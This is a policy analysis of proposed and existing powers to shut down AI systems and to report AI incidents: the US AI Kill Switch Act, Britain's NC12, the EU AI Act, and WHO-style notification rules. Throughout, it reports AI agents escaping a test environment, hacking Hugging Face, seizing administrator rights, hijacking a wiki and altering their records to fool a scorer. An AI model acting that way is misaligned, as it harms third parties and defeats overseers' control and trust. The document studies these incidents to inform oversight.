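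The bill's biggest weakness is that it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's four incidents also began in tests. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the July incident, but the bill might well not have covered that incident.

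The bill would arguably have applied to the OpenAI incident, because the red-teaming it excludes is defined as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and a research model that earns nothing falls outside the revenue test. Lawmakers could fix this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, and by covering unreleased models from companies already large enough to fall under the bill.

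Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check this through an audit or inspection and send a report to Congress. A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

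Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine is about 15 times what the smallest covered company earns from its system in a day. But it comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose less money by paying the fine than by switching it off. For the largest companies, the more serious threat is that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

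In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then chair the House Democratic caucus, which should help.

### Britain's proposed powers over data centres

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let a British minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or only of an AI system running there. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it with eleven others, including Conservatives, as new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

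The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The AI could be acting by itself or on a criminal's instructions.

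NC12 sets a higher bar than the American bill in one way, since misbehaviour alone would not be enough. That makes sense because closing a data centre affects far more people than stopping a single model. But the minister could act before the harm occurred, which is also sensible because the worst harm may be impossible to undo.

Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, give ministers a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and ministers could then close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The exercises would be particularly useful, since American officials who took part in a simulated AI emergency at RAND in 2025 did not know which systems to disconnect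 first.

| | Order to isolate a person in England | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A magistrate | Homeland Security Secretary | A minister |
| What they must find | A risk of significant harm to others | That an incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk |
| Necessary and proportionate? | Must be necessary | Must be proportionate | No explicit test |
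| Time limit | 28 days, renewable | None | None |
| Who can review it | The court | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Parliament, which gets a report within seven days; the High Court in some cases |

The High Court could cancel or change a minister's measures and order compensation, which the American bill does not offer. But NC12 lets operators seek these remedies only when ministers use their enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court mainly considers whether a minister acted lawfully.

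Neither proposal has a time limit, which is the easiest problem to fix. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. A deadline for shutdown orders would make the government show its evidence when it renewed one. A dangerous system might come back because an official missed the deadline, but renewing an order takes little work if the evidence is good.

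MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, and by July the bill had moved to the House of Lords. MPs had apparently not added the clause, since peers soon asked for a similar power. The peers called it a "vital safety net", according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government then opposed the idea. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Parliament could still pass such a clause, but is unlikely to do so without government support.

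The Cabinet Office's argument is strong against blocking access to a foreign model, but weaker against NC12. A data centre in London is subject to British law, and most of Britain's data centres are in or around London. If an AI system running in one of them were attacking hospitals, the existence of AI systems in other countries would not be a reason to leave it running. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a different objection in the same report, that a British off-switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States. He may be right, but smaller emergencies, in which an off-switch could help, are also possible.

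The government has proposed a different power, which applies to a model's users. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government clause under which ministers could direct providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to remove or disable it, if it posed a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the supplier could be anywhere in the world. A minister could therefore tell a power company to stop using a foreign AI model, though the model would keep running. Ministers could also require the company to keep the direction secret, which would make mistakes harder to notice.

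In October the government went further when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises a new government clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause does not let ministers shut anything down, but they would need the kind of evidence that inspections and tests provide to justify a shutdown.

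### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission can already require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act, whose rules for such models it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine can therefore rise with the company's size, unlike the American bill's daily fines. But the Commission's power is over a product's sale, and the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so it might not have applied to OpenAI's research model in July.

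In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export law, which controls what may go to foreign countries and foreign citizens, against two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office says the department "had to awkwardly use" the law to shut the models down. In the 16 June debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the MP Chi Onwurah described the measure more narrowly, as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. The block was temporary, and by late July the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5.

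Probably the best argument for a dedicated law is that a sufficiently alarmed government will use whatever law it has, even one that does not fit the danger. An export law is a poor fit because a model that is dangerous in foreign hands may be just as dangerous in American ones, and because such a law does nothing about a model that is misbehaving by itself. A law written for the purpose can at least specify who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal.

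### Which powers would reach an escaped copy

All these powers work best on a model that a known company is running and selling. They do much less in the other cases.

| Power | Escaped copy | Openly released model | Data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, unless the copy is on a covered company's machines | Only the developer's own paid service | Yes, if a covered company runs its model there |
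| NC12 | In Britain, but only if the copy serves users there | If it runs in a British data centre and serves users there | No |
| Britain's supplier directions | No | Can stop essential services from using it | Can stop essential services from using what runs there |
| EU market powers | No | Can require its withdrawal, but not from people who have it | Can stop sales in the EU, but not the machines |
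| US export controls | No | Little, once anyone can download it | Can restrict access to American models and chips |

The first column is the most worrying. NC12 comes closest, because it would allow a minister to close a building regardless of who owned the software inside. But it applies only to AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An escaped copy secretly using a stolen account would not be available to anyone, so a minister who followed the text might have no power to stop it.

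Public health law avoids this problem by basing orders on the danger, whatever its cause. A magistrate can close a contaminated building without knowing how the contamination got there. An equivalent AI law would let a court or minister order any cloud company or data centre in the country to stop a particular program, on evidence that an uncontrolled AI system was running it. This order would be narrower than closing the whole building, and the cloud company would often comply willingly, since the AI system would probably not be paying for the computing power it used.

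No national law solves the problem of an AI copy running abroad. A country can ask the host government for help or block traffic from the data centre where the copy is running. Blocking protects only the blocking country's own networks, and a copy that can move to another address will soon get around it.

### Measures of last resort

Stopping one program doesn't help if nobody knows where all its copies are. Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much essential infrastructure they disrupt. Each class includes circuit breakers for accidents and escalating steps against an adversarial AI.

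| Class | What it disrupts | After an accident: circuit breakers | Against an adversary: escalating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes and points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems to fight it |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, cutting a country's network into separate parts | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, working with other countries |
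| 2 | Essential infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between them | Turning off electricity and factories |

OpenAI's response in July was Class 0, and most orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would be too. An order under NC12 could reach Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects few emergencies to fall just above Class 0, because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. If that is right, a government that is ready to close one data centre is still unprepared for emergencies above Class 0.

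Circuit breakers suit the lower classes, because a false alarm there does little harm. They are also politically easier to introduce, since nuclear power stations and electricity grids already have similar mechanisms. In Class 2, however, turning off the electricity could interrupt medical care and supplies of food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would generally reserve the decision for the highest political leaders and require very strong evidence. Such evidence may not arrive in time, which is a good reason to put more effort into the smaller measures.

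Some measures would have to work worldwide. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three ways to fight an AI system that had spread across the world's computers: using another AI, shutting down the internet, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse.

The AI could be a "hunter/killer" that finds and deletes the rogue system. Gruetzemacher warns that to be effective it would probably need to be as free of constraints as its target, which would risk a second loss of control. Vermeer's other version is a sort of digital vermin that spreads quickly and competes with the rogue AI for computing power, though Vermeer is unsure that it could compete successfully. Welchia, a computer worm released in August 2003, is a discouraging precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, and repaired the flaw Blaster had exploited, but its own traffic overloaded many networks.

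Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the internet particularly difficult. Tens of thousands of separate organisations run its networks, and no one can give orders to all of them. A single government can do a lot within its own borders. Egypt cut off nearly all internet access for five days in 2011. The OECD estimated that this cost at least $90 million, not counting the wider damage to the economy. Gruetzemacher argues that even partial disruption could help, but expects an AI system to go on spreading. Cutting the network mainly stops copies of the system from communicating and reaching new machines, while every existing copy keeps running.

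A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage computers, other electronics and power lines over a huge area. The effects are hard to predict. When the United States tested a weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' lights stayed on. Modern electronics are probably more sensitive, but some data centres have shielding and hospitals generally do not. A pulse could therefore destroy equipment that keeps patients alive and leave the targeted copy of the AI running.

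A government could not rely on any of these three today. Two would do enormous damage even if they worked perfectly. The hunter/killer AI would not, but nobody has shown that it would work.

### What a shutdown would cost

Even closing a single data centre can do serious harm, because many customers share the same machines. A hospital's records, a bank's payments and a misbehaving AI model may all be in one building. Onwurah told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's public cloud market, and that the government does not track how much it depends on them. A minister who had to decide within an hour would not know which public services a shutdown would stop. The government should list which services run in which data centres, whether or not it wants a kill switch, because the list would also be useful in ordinary outages.

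Accidents and cyberattacks give some idea of what a shutdown would cost. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals had to postpone operations. In a Commons debate, MPs cited an estimate that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company and its suppliers between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. That attack disrupted production for weeks, and a planned shutdown should be shorter, but a large data centre serves many companies.

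Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the measures would do. This is a sensible starting point, but officials will rarely be sure that an alarm is real or that a shutdown would work. If closing a data centre costs £2 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the harm, the harm has to exceed £20 billion to make the closure worthwhile. If stopping one model costs £20 million and has the same chance of success, the harm only has to exceed £200 million. In most emergencies, narrow measures will therefore be justified at a much lower level of harm than broad ones.

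Governments can also prepare in advance so that shutdowns do less harm. Switching to a backup or an earlier version of a model, as the American bill suggests, would help a hospital that uses AI to read scans, as long as the earlier version does not have the same fault. If a data centre that holds a hospital's records is about to close, the hospital needs a copy of them elsewhere. For the most drastic measures, Gruetzemacher recommends preparing supplies of food and medicine, and argues that leaders will be more willing to act if they know the country can cope.

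### Misuse, theft and disobedience

Critics of the American bill worry most about who would control shutdowns. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, objects that the bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". The bill's sponsors can answer that the Secretary must find that an incident has occurred, consult two other officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and that a court can overturn the decision.

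The critics still have a point, because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is so broad that a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident that fits. The first appeal goes to the person who issued the order, and the order could last indefinitely. Officials can stretch public health powers too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC used a law about preventing the spread of disease to ban evictions across much of the United States, until the Supreme Court blocked the ban in August 2021. A time limit and a quick hearing before a judge would answer much of the criticism without slowing the first response.

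Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but not what voters think of these details, since few would have known about them. Another supporter, Mark Beall of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, makes an economic case. He compares the switch to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and expects companies with reliable controls to win more customers. If he is right, companies have a good reason to build the controls without a law, so the strongest case for the law is the emergency power.

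A shutdown switch is also a target, because an attacker who could send a false order to every data centre in Britain could shut them all down without breaking into any of them. In the June debate, MPs of several parties raised a similar fear that someone abroad might be able to turn off Chinese-made equipment. One cited hundreds of Chinese buses in Norway and Denmark. The AI system might also attack the switch, since OpenAI's agents took administrator rights over one of the company's servers in June.

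In the safest design, staff at the data centre would confirm a minister's order by calling back on a separate line, then turn off the machines by hand. The minister's message could not turn anything off by itself. This would take several minutes, which is too slow for a fast-moving accident but acceptable for an order that already had to go through a minister. For power stations, Gruetzemacher wants physical switches that nobody can bypass through a computer, and two people to approve any restart.

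Britain also depends on services that another country can turn off. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the argument that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. The American restrictions on Fable 5 support this argument, because British users lost access through a decision in Washington and had no right to a hearing in Britain. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cut off users worldwide, and the bill does not require the Secretary to consult any other country.

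An order to a company works only if the company knows how to carry it out. A fine of $20 million a day would have done little to speed up OpenAI's ten-day search for the last version of its research model. Timing is also a problem, because the American bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack.

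If Congress passes the bill, the Homeland Security Department could use its annual rules to require shutdown drills, with a time limit of a few hours and inspectors checking for copies that are still running. A company that fails a drill can fix its records before anyone has to issue a real order.

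## Alerting victims, governments and other countries

On 6 July 2026, two days before its agents got back onto the internet, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw in the program behind its package server, which agents had used to make themselves administrators. Software companies have shared such warnings for decades, and this one let JFrog start on a repair. But the warning was about the software. AI developers had no agreed way to tell other companies that AI agents were finding such flaws by themselves, which those companies might have wanted to know.

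In public health, international law says who must warn whom.

### How a country reports an outbreak

WHO's *International Health Regulations* describes rules that bind 196 countries. Each country names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can contact at any hour. When something worrying happens, officials work through four questions, which are in Annex 2 of the regulations:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
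- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, it must notify WHO whatever the answers. The 24 hours start once officials have assessed the event, so a slow assessment can delay the alert without breaking the rule. Officials who know too little to answer the questions should still consult WHO in private.

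WHO also follows up unofficial reports, such as news stories and rumours among doctors. It asks the country concerned whether a report is true, and the country has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. Countries don't always meet this deadline. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and China replied on 3 January.

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the country where it is happening and a committee of outside experts. The country cannot veto the decision. The Director-General then recommends measures, which are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed.

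WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the changes. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that needs a rapid joint response and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is very likely to do so. They also put more pressure on countries that refuse help. When a country refuses, WHO should now tell other countries what it knows about a serious risk, which was previously optional.

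The amended text has applied since 19 September 2025, but only to 182 of the 196 countries. The United States is the most important of the other 14. New India Abroad (2025) reports that the United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, having already given notice that it would leave WHO. Italy and Israel also announced that they would reject the amendments. Countries not covered by the amendments remain bound by the older version.

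### The four questions in July 2026

The Annex 2 questions need few changes to fit an AI incident. They would cover damage to computer systems instead of illness, and bans on models instead of bans on travellers.

| Question | 27 June: OpenAI's first alert | 13 to 16 July: Hugging Face investigates | 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | No sign of it yet | Yes: the attackers had passwords and private code | Yes |
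| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: agents were using a server as a message board | Yes: an AI system had run the whole attack | Yes |
| Likely to affect other countries? | Not as far as responders knew | Yes: Hugging Face has users worldwide | Yes |
| Restrictions likely? | No | Unlikely | Possible: Washington had restricted two Anthropic models in June |
| What the answers require | A private consultation | Notice within 24 hours | Notice within 24 hours |

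A rule like this would have changed little for OpenAI in late July, because its notice would have been due on 21 July, the day it told the public.

A notice from Hugging Face would have been much more useful. If the company had made a first assessment on 13 July, when it locked the agents out, its government could have alerted others by 14 July. A coordinator could then have asked the few companies with sufficiently capable models whether one of theirs was responsible, much as WHO asks a country about a rumoured outbreak. OpenAI would have had a reason to check its hacking tests five days before its own alarm went off. Hugging Face's evidence eventually included the name of OpenAI's package server. If investigators had already found that name, one telephone call to OpenAI might have confirmed where the agents came from.

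OpenAI might still have answered wrongly, since it apparently did not suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. A coordinator should therefore request a records search with a deadline, not only an opinion.

### What AI laws require

Three American states have passed laws on reporting AI incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. One of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

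The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that OpenAI's agents may have been deceptive, and that the test was arguably not designed to bring out deception, since its purpose was to measure hacking. But they doubted that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

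Evidence of deception has become stronger since then, because OpenAI's August report describes agents trying to erase or alter their own records to fool the scorer. The catastrophic-risk requirement is still difficult to meet. California's definition mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which fits what happened in July, but only if they could contribute to harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably conclude that the company had nothing to report.

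Arnold and Llerena see a basic flaw in this approach. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous the event was before it knows whether to report, even though reports are partly meant to help people answer those questions.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must do so "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets deadlines in days. Signing the code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

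| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | For what events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments | WHO | 24 hours after assessment | Two "yes" answers, or a listed disease |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Three kinds of harm, one kind of deception |
| California: SB 53, urgent cases | The same developers | Police or another public safety authority | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
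| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The same as California's 15-day rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | The same authorities | 2 days | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
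| | | | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the removal of weights |
| | | | 10 days | A death |
| | | | 15 days | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

If all of these rules had covered the July incident and the clock had started on 20 July, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the incident before any of these dates, so the deadlines were not the main problem in this case, but they would be far too slow for a system that was still spreading.

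The European reports would also contain much more than the American ones. The first must cover the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The company then updates it every four weeks and sends a final version, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to Arnold and Llerena, the American laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

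None of these rules on AI incidents requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic also contacted the companies its models had broken into. A less scrupulous developer could report to a regulator without warning the victim, who might keep using compromised passwords for weeks. In its plan for future incidents, OpenAI promises to settle who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company much discretion.

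A developer that has good reason to think its system entered someone else's computers should be legally required to tell the owner within 24 hours. The notice should cover which accounts and machines the system used, when it used them, what it copied and whether it has stopped. Victims should hear at least as soon as governments do, because they are the ones who can change the passwords.

### Whether internal tests are covered

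California's law does not exclude a model just because it is unreleased, so the open question is whether an incident fits the law's definition. It is less clear that European law applies to tests at all.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the July incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because it happened in an internal test of an unreleased model. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since developers run the most demanding tests before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* interprets Article 55 the same way.

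Recital 115 of the EU AI Act says that a provider should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use" of a model, and the code of practice covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". These passages suggest that the rules were meant to cover more than released products. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't override one of its articles, and the code is voluntary.

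Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. Unfortunately, a test that reaches real companies by accident does not fit the Act's definition of such testing, which is a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose.

A separate exclusion covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this exclusion is narrow, and that a model used inside the company can come under the Act without being sold. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write its everyday code might therefore have to report incidents the model causes. OpenAI's research model is a harder case because OpenAI describes it as a prototype.

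The most promising argument for bringing the July incident within the rules is probably that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. It powered only a small share of the agents in the attack, but nobody could explain what those agents did without describing the rest. The argument would not cover a future incident that involved only unreleased models.

### The Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission privately about their incidents before going public, an official said on 31 July, as quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can now demand documents and commission independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code.

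In August, the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). This was its first regulatory step under the Act.

OpenAI did send the Commission a formal report about a different incident, its agents' takeover of a disused German wiki in the spring, which it confirmed publicly on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm.

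On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on AI to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions to leading developers cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

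By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would avoid the question of whether the companies had to report them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. But lawyers doubt that this duty covers tests either, and a dispute could take years. Küsters suggests a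 much quicker route, in which the Commission would use the code of practice or new guidance to clarify how companies should report incidents in tests.

### Proposals for warning other countries

Even a perfect European law would only get information about an incident to officials in Brussels. Someone would still need to pass it on to a company in Brazil or Japan whose passwords an AI agent had stolen.

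The simplest proposal is for each country to name one office that others can contact about AI incidents at any hour, like a National IHR Focal Point. A foreign government that wanted to warn Britain today could reasonably call the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre or the incident team that ministers announced in October. Any of the three could serve as the contact, provided other governments knew which one to call.

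Countries could also agree on a shared severity scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, China's standards committee and OpenAI are each using or writing their own. Nuclear regulators have shared a seven-level scale since 1990, which helps officials and the public compare accidents. The scale has been less useful in the first days of an emergency. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then at 5, and took a month to raise it to 7. An alert about an AI system should therefore never have to wait for agreement on its severity level.

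Chatham House proposes building on the international network of AI safety and security institutes, whose staff already test models together. Some of the institutes also have agreements with the leading developers. Allied countries could form rapid-response teams from these institutes to help diagnose an incident wherever it occurred, as WHO does with doctors. The law allows some of the information sharing this would require. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed an agreement to protect it. But they also note that some American state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of models, which could prevent a state office from passing on a warning.

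Chatham House also recommends that governments settle the purpose, wording and main obligations of a ready-made crisis agreement in advance. Its other parts should be modular, so that leaders can choose those that fit the crisis, and existing institutions should be ready to carry it out. Governments may find it easier to agree on a draft than on a treaty, since they can leave the hardest questions about enforcement until later. Some measures don't need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

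Chatham House's example is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. A full draft was ready years before governments were willing to sign. That problem developed slowly, so the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a better test of the idea. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the disaster, helped by guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985.

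Such an agreement can't guarantee that a country will report an accident promptly. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation, two days after the accident. An AI system may cross a border without being detected.

### The cost of speaking first

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the coronavirus, which WHO soon named Omicron. Two days later Britain suspended flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the United States and many others imposed their own restrictions. Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so it had already reached Europe. The International Health Regulations require countries to justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice, but countries face no penalty if they don't. Another government might reasonably decide to wait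 before reporting the next variant.

OpenAI also faced political and legal pressure after its disclosure. Members of Congress introduced a shutdown bill within two days. The Next Web reports that 15 states told the company to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a commentator named Laseter warns that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave government and industry less informed.

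That concern is fair, but the comparison with South Africa is too generous to the developers. South African scientists found a virus they had not made, whereas OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. Hugging Face is a closer match to South Africa because it reported an attack it had not caused and risked losing customers by doing so. Victims who report promptly deserve the strongest protection.

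Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $20 million in legal fees and lost business, and getting caught hiding it costs $100 million. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 20 per cent. That chance was high for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already published its own account, and much lower for Anthropic, because the first victims it contacted had noticed nothing. Anthropic still disclosed its intrusions within a week of finding them, so companies don't always make this calculation, but it would be unwise to rely on them to disclose against their financial interest.

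Governments can change the calculation in three ways:

- Protecting early reporters lowers the cost of disclosure. If it falls to $10 million, disclosure pays as soon as the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent.
- Doubling the cost of getting caught to $200 million has exactly the same effect, and lets nobody off.
- Better detection by outsiders raises the chance of getting caught. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers, which could help here.

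A serious drawback of heavier penalties is that they give companies a reason not to search their records, since a company that never searches has no findings to hide. Anthropic found its intrusions only because it went looking, and a law that punished it heavily for what it found would discourage other companies from looking. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments, which companies may skip or do badly if the results create a duty to report. They suggest setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports.

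Aviation offers a workable compromise. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run system within ten days generally avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version could protect a developer that reported an incident to the victim and the government within 24 hours. Regulators could not fine the developer for mistakes in that first notice or use the notice as proof of fault. They could still gather their own evidence, and the victim could claim compensation. A developer that deliberately left something out would lose the protection.

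Such a rule would go further than the Commission has so far. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop it from investigating what the report describes. It should remain free to investigate, because the public needs to know why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June, and the company should not be able to avoid that question by reporting the incident first.

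Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that would make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Full records would let anyone check a company's account, but attackers could also learn the methods from them. Giving the records to independent investigators, as happens after a plane crash, would be safer. Küsters points out that aviation investigators also cover test flights, whereas Europe's AI rules are weakest on testing.

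### Who could do WHO's job

WHO can learn about an outbreak from many sources, because sick people go to doctors and doctors share what they see. Far fewer people know what an AI developer's agents are doing, and most of those people work for the developer. An international coordinator would therefore need access to companies' records, enough experts to understand them, and the trust of governments that don't trust each other, and no existing body has all three.

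The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but it is small. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect, and the EU has since been adding 38 people to monitor companies. The office can also fine the companies it hears from, so their lawyers will want to check every message, which is a poor arrangement for an alert that has to go out within hours.

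The United Nations includes all the rival states but has no access to the leading models. The OECD's monitor of news reports is somewhat like WHO's collection of unofficial reports. The monitor has an entry on the July attack, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but it has no procedure for asking a company whether a story is true, which is the step that makes WHO's collection useful.

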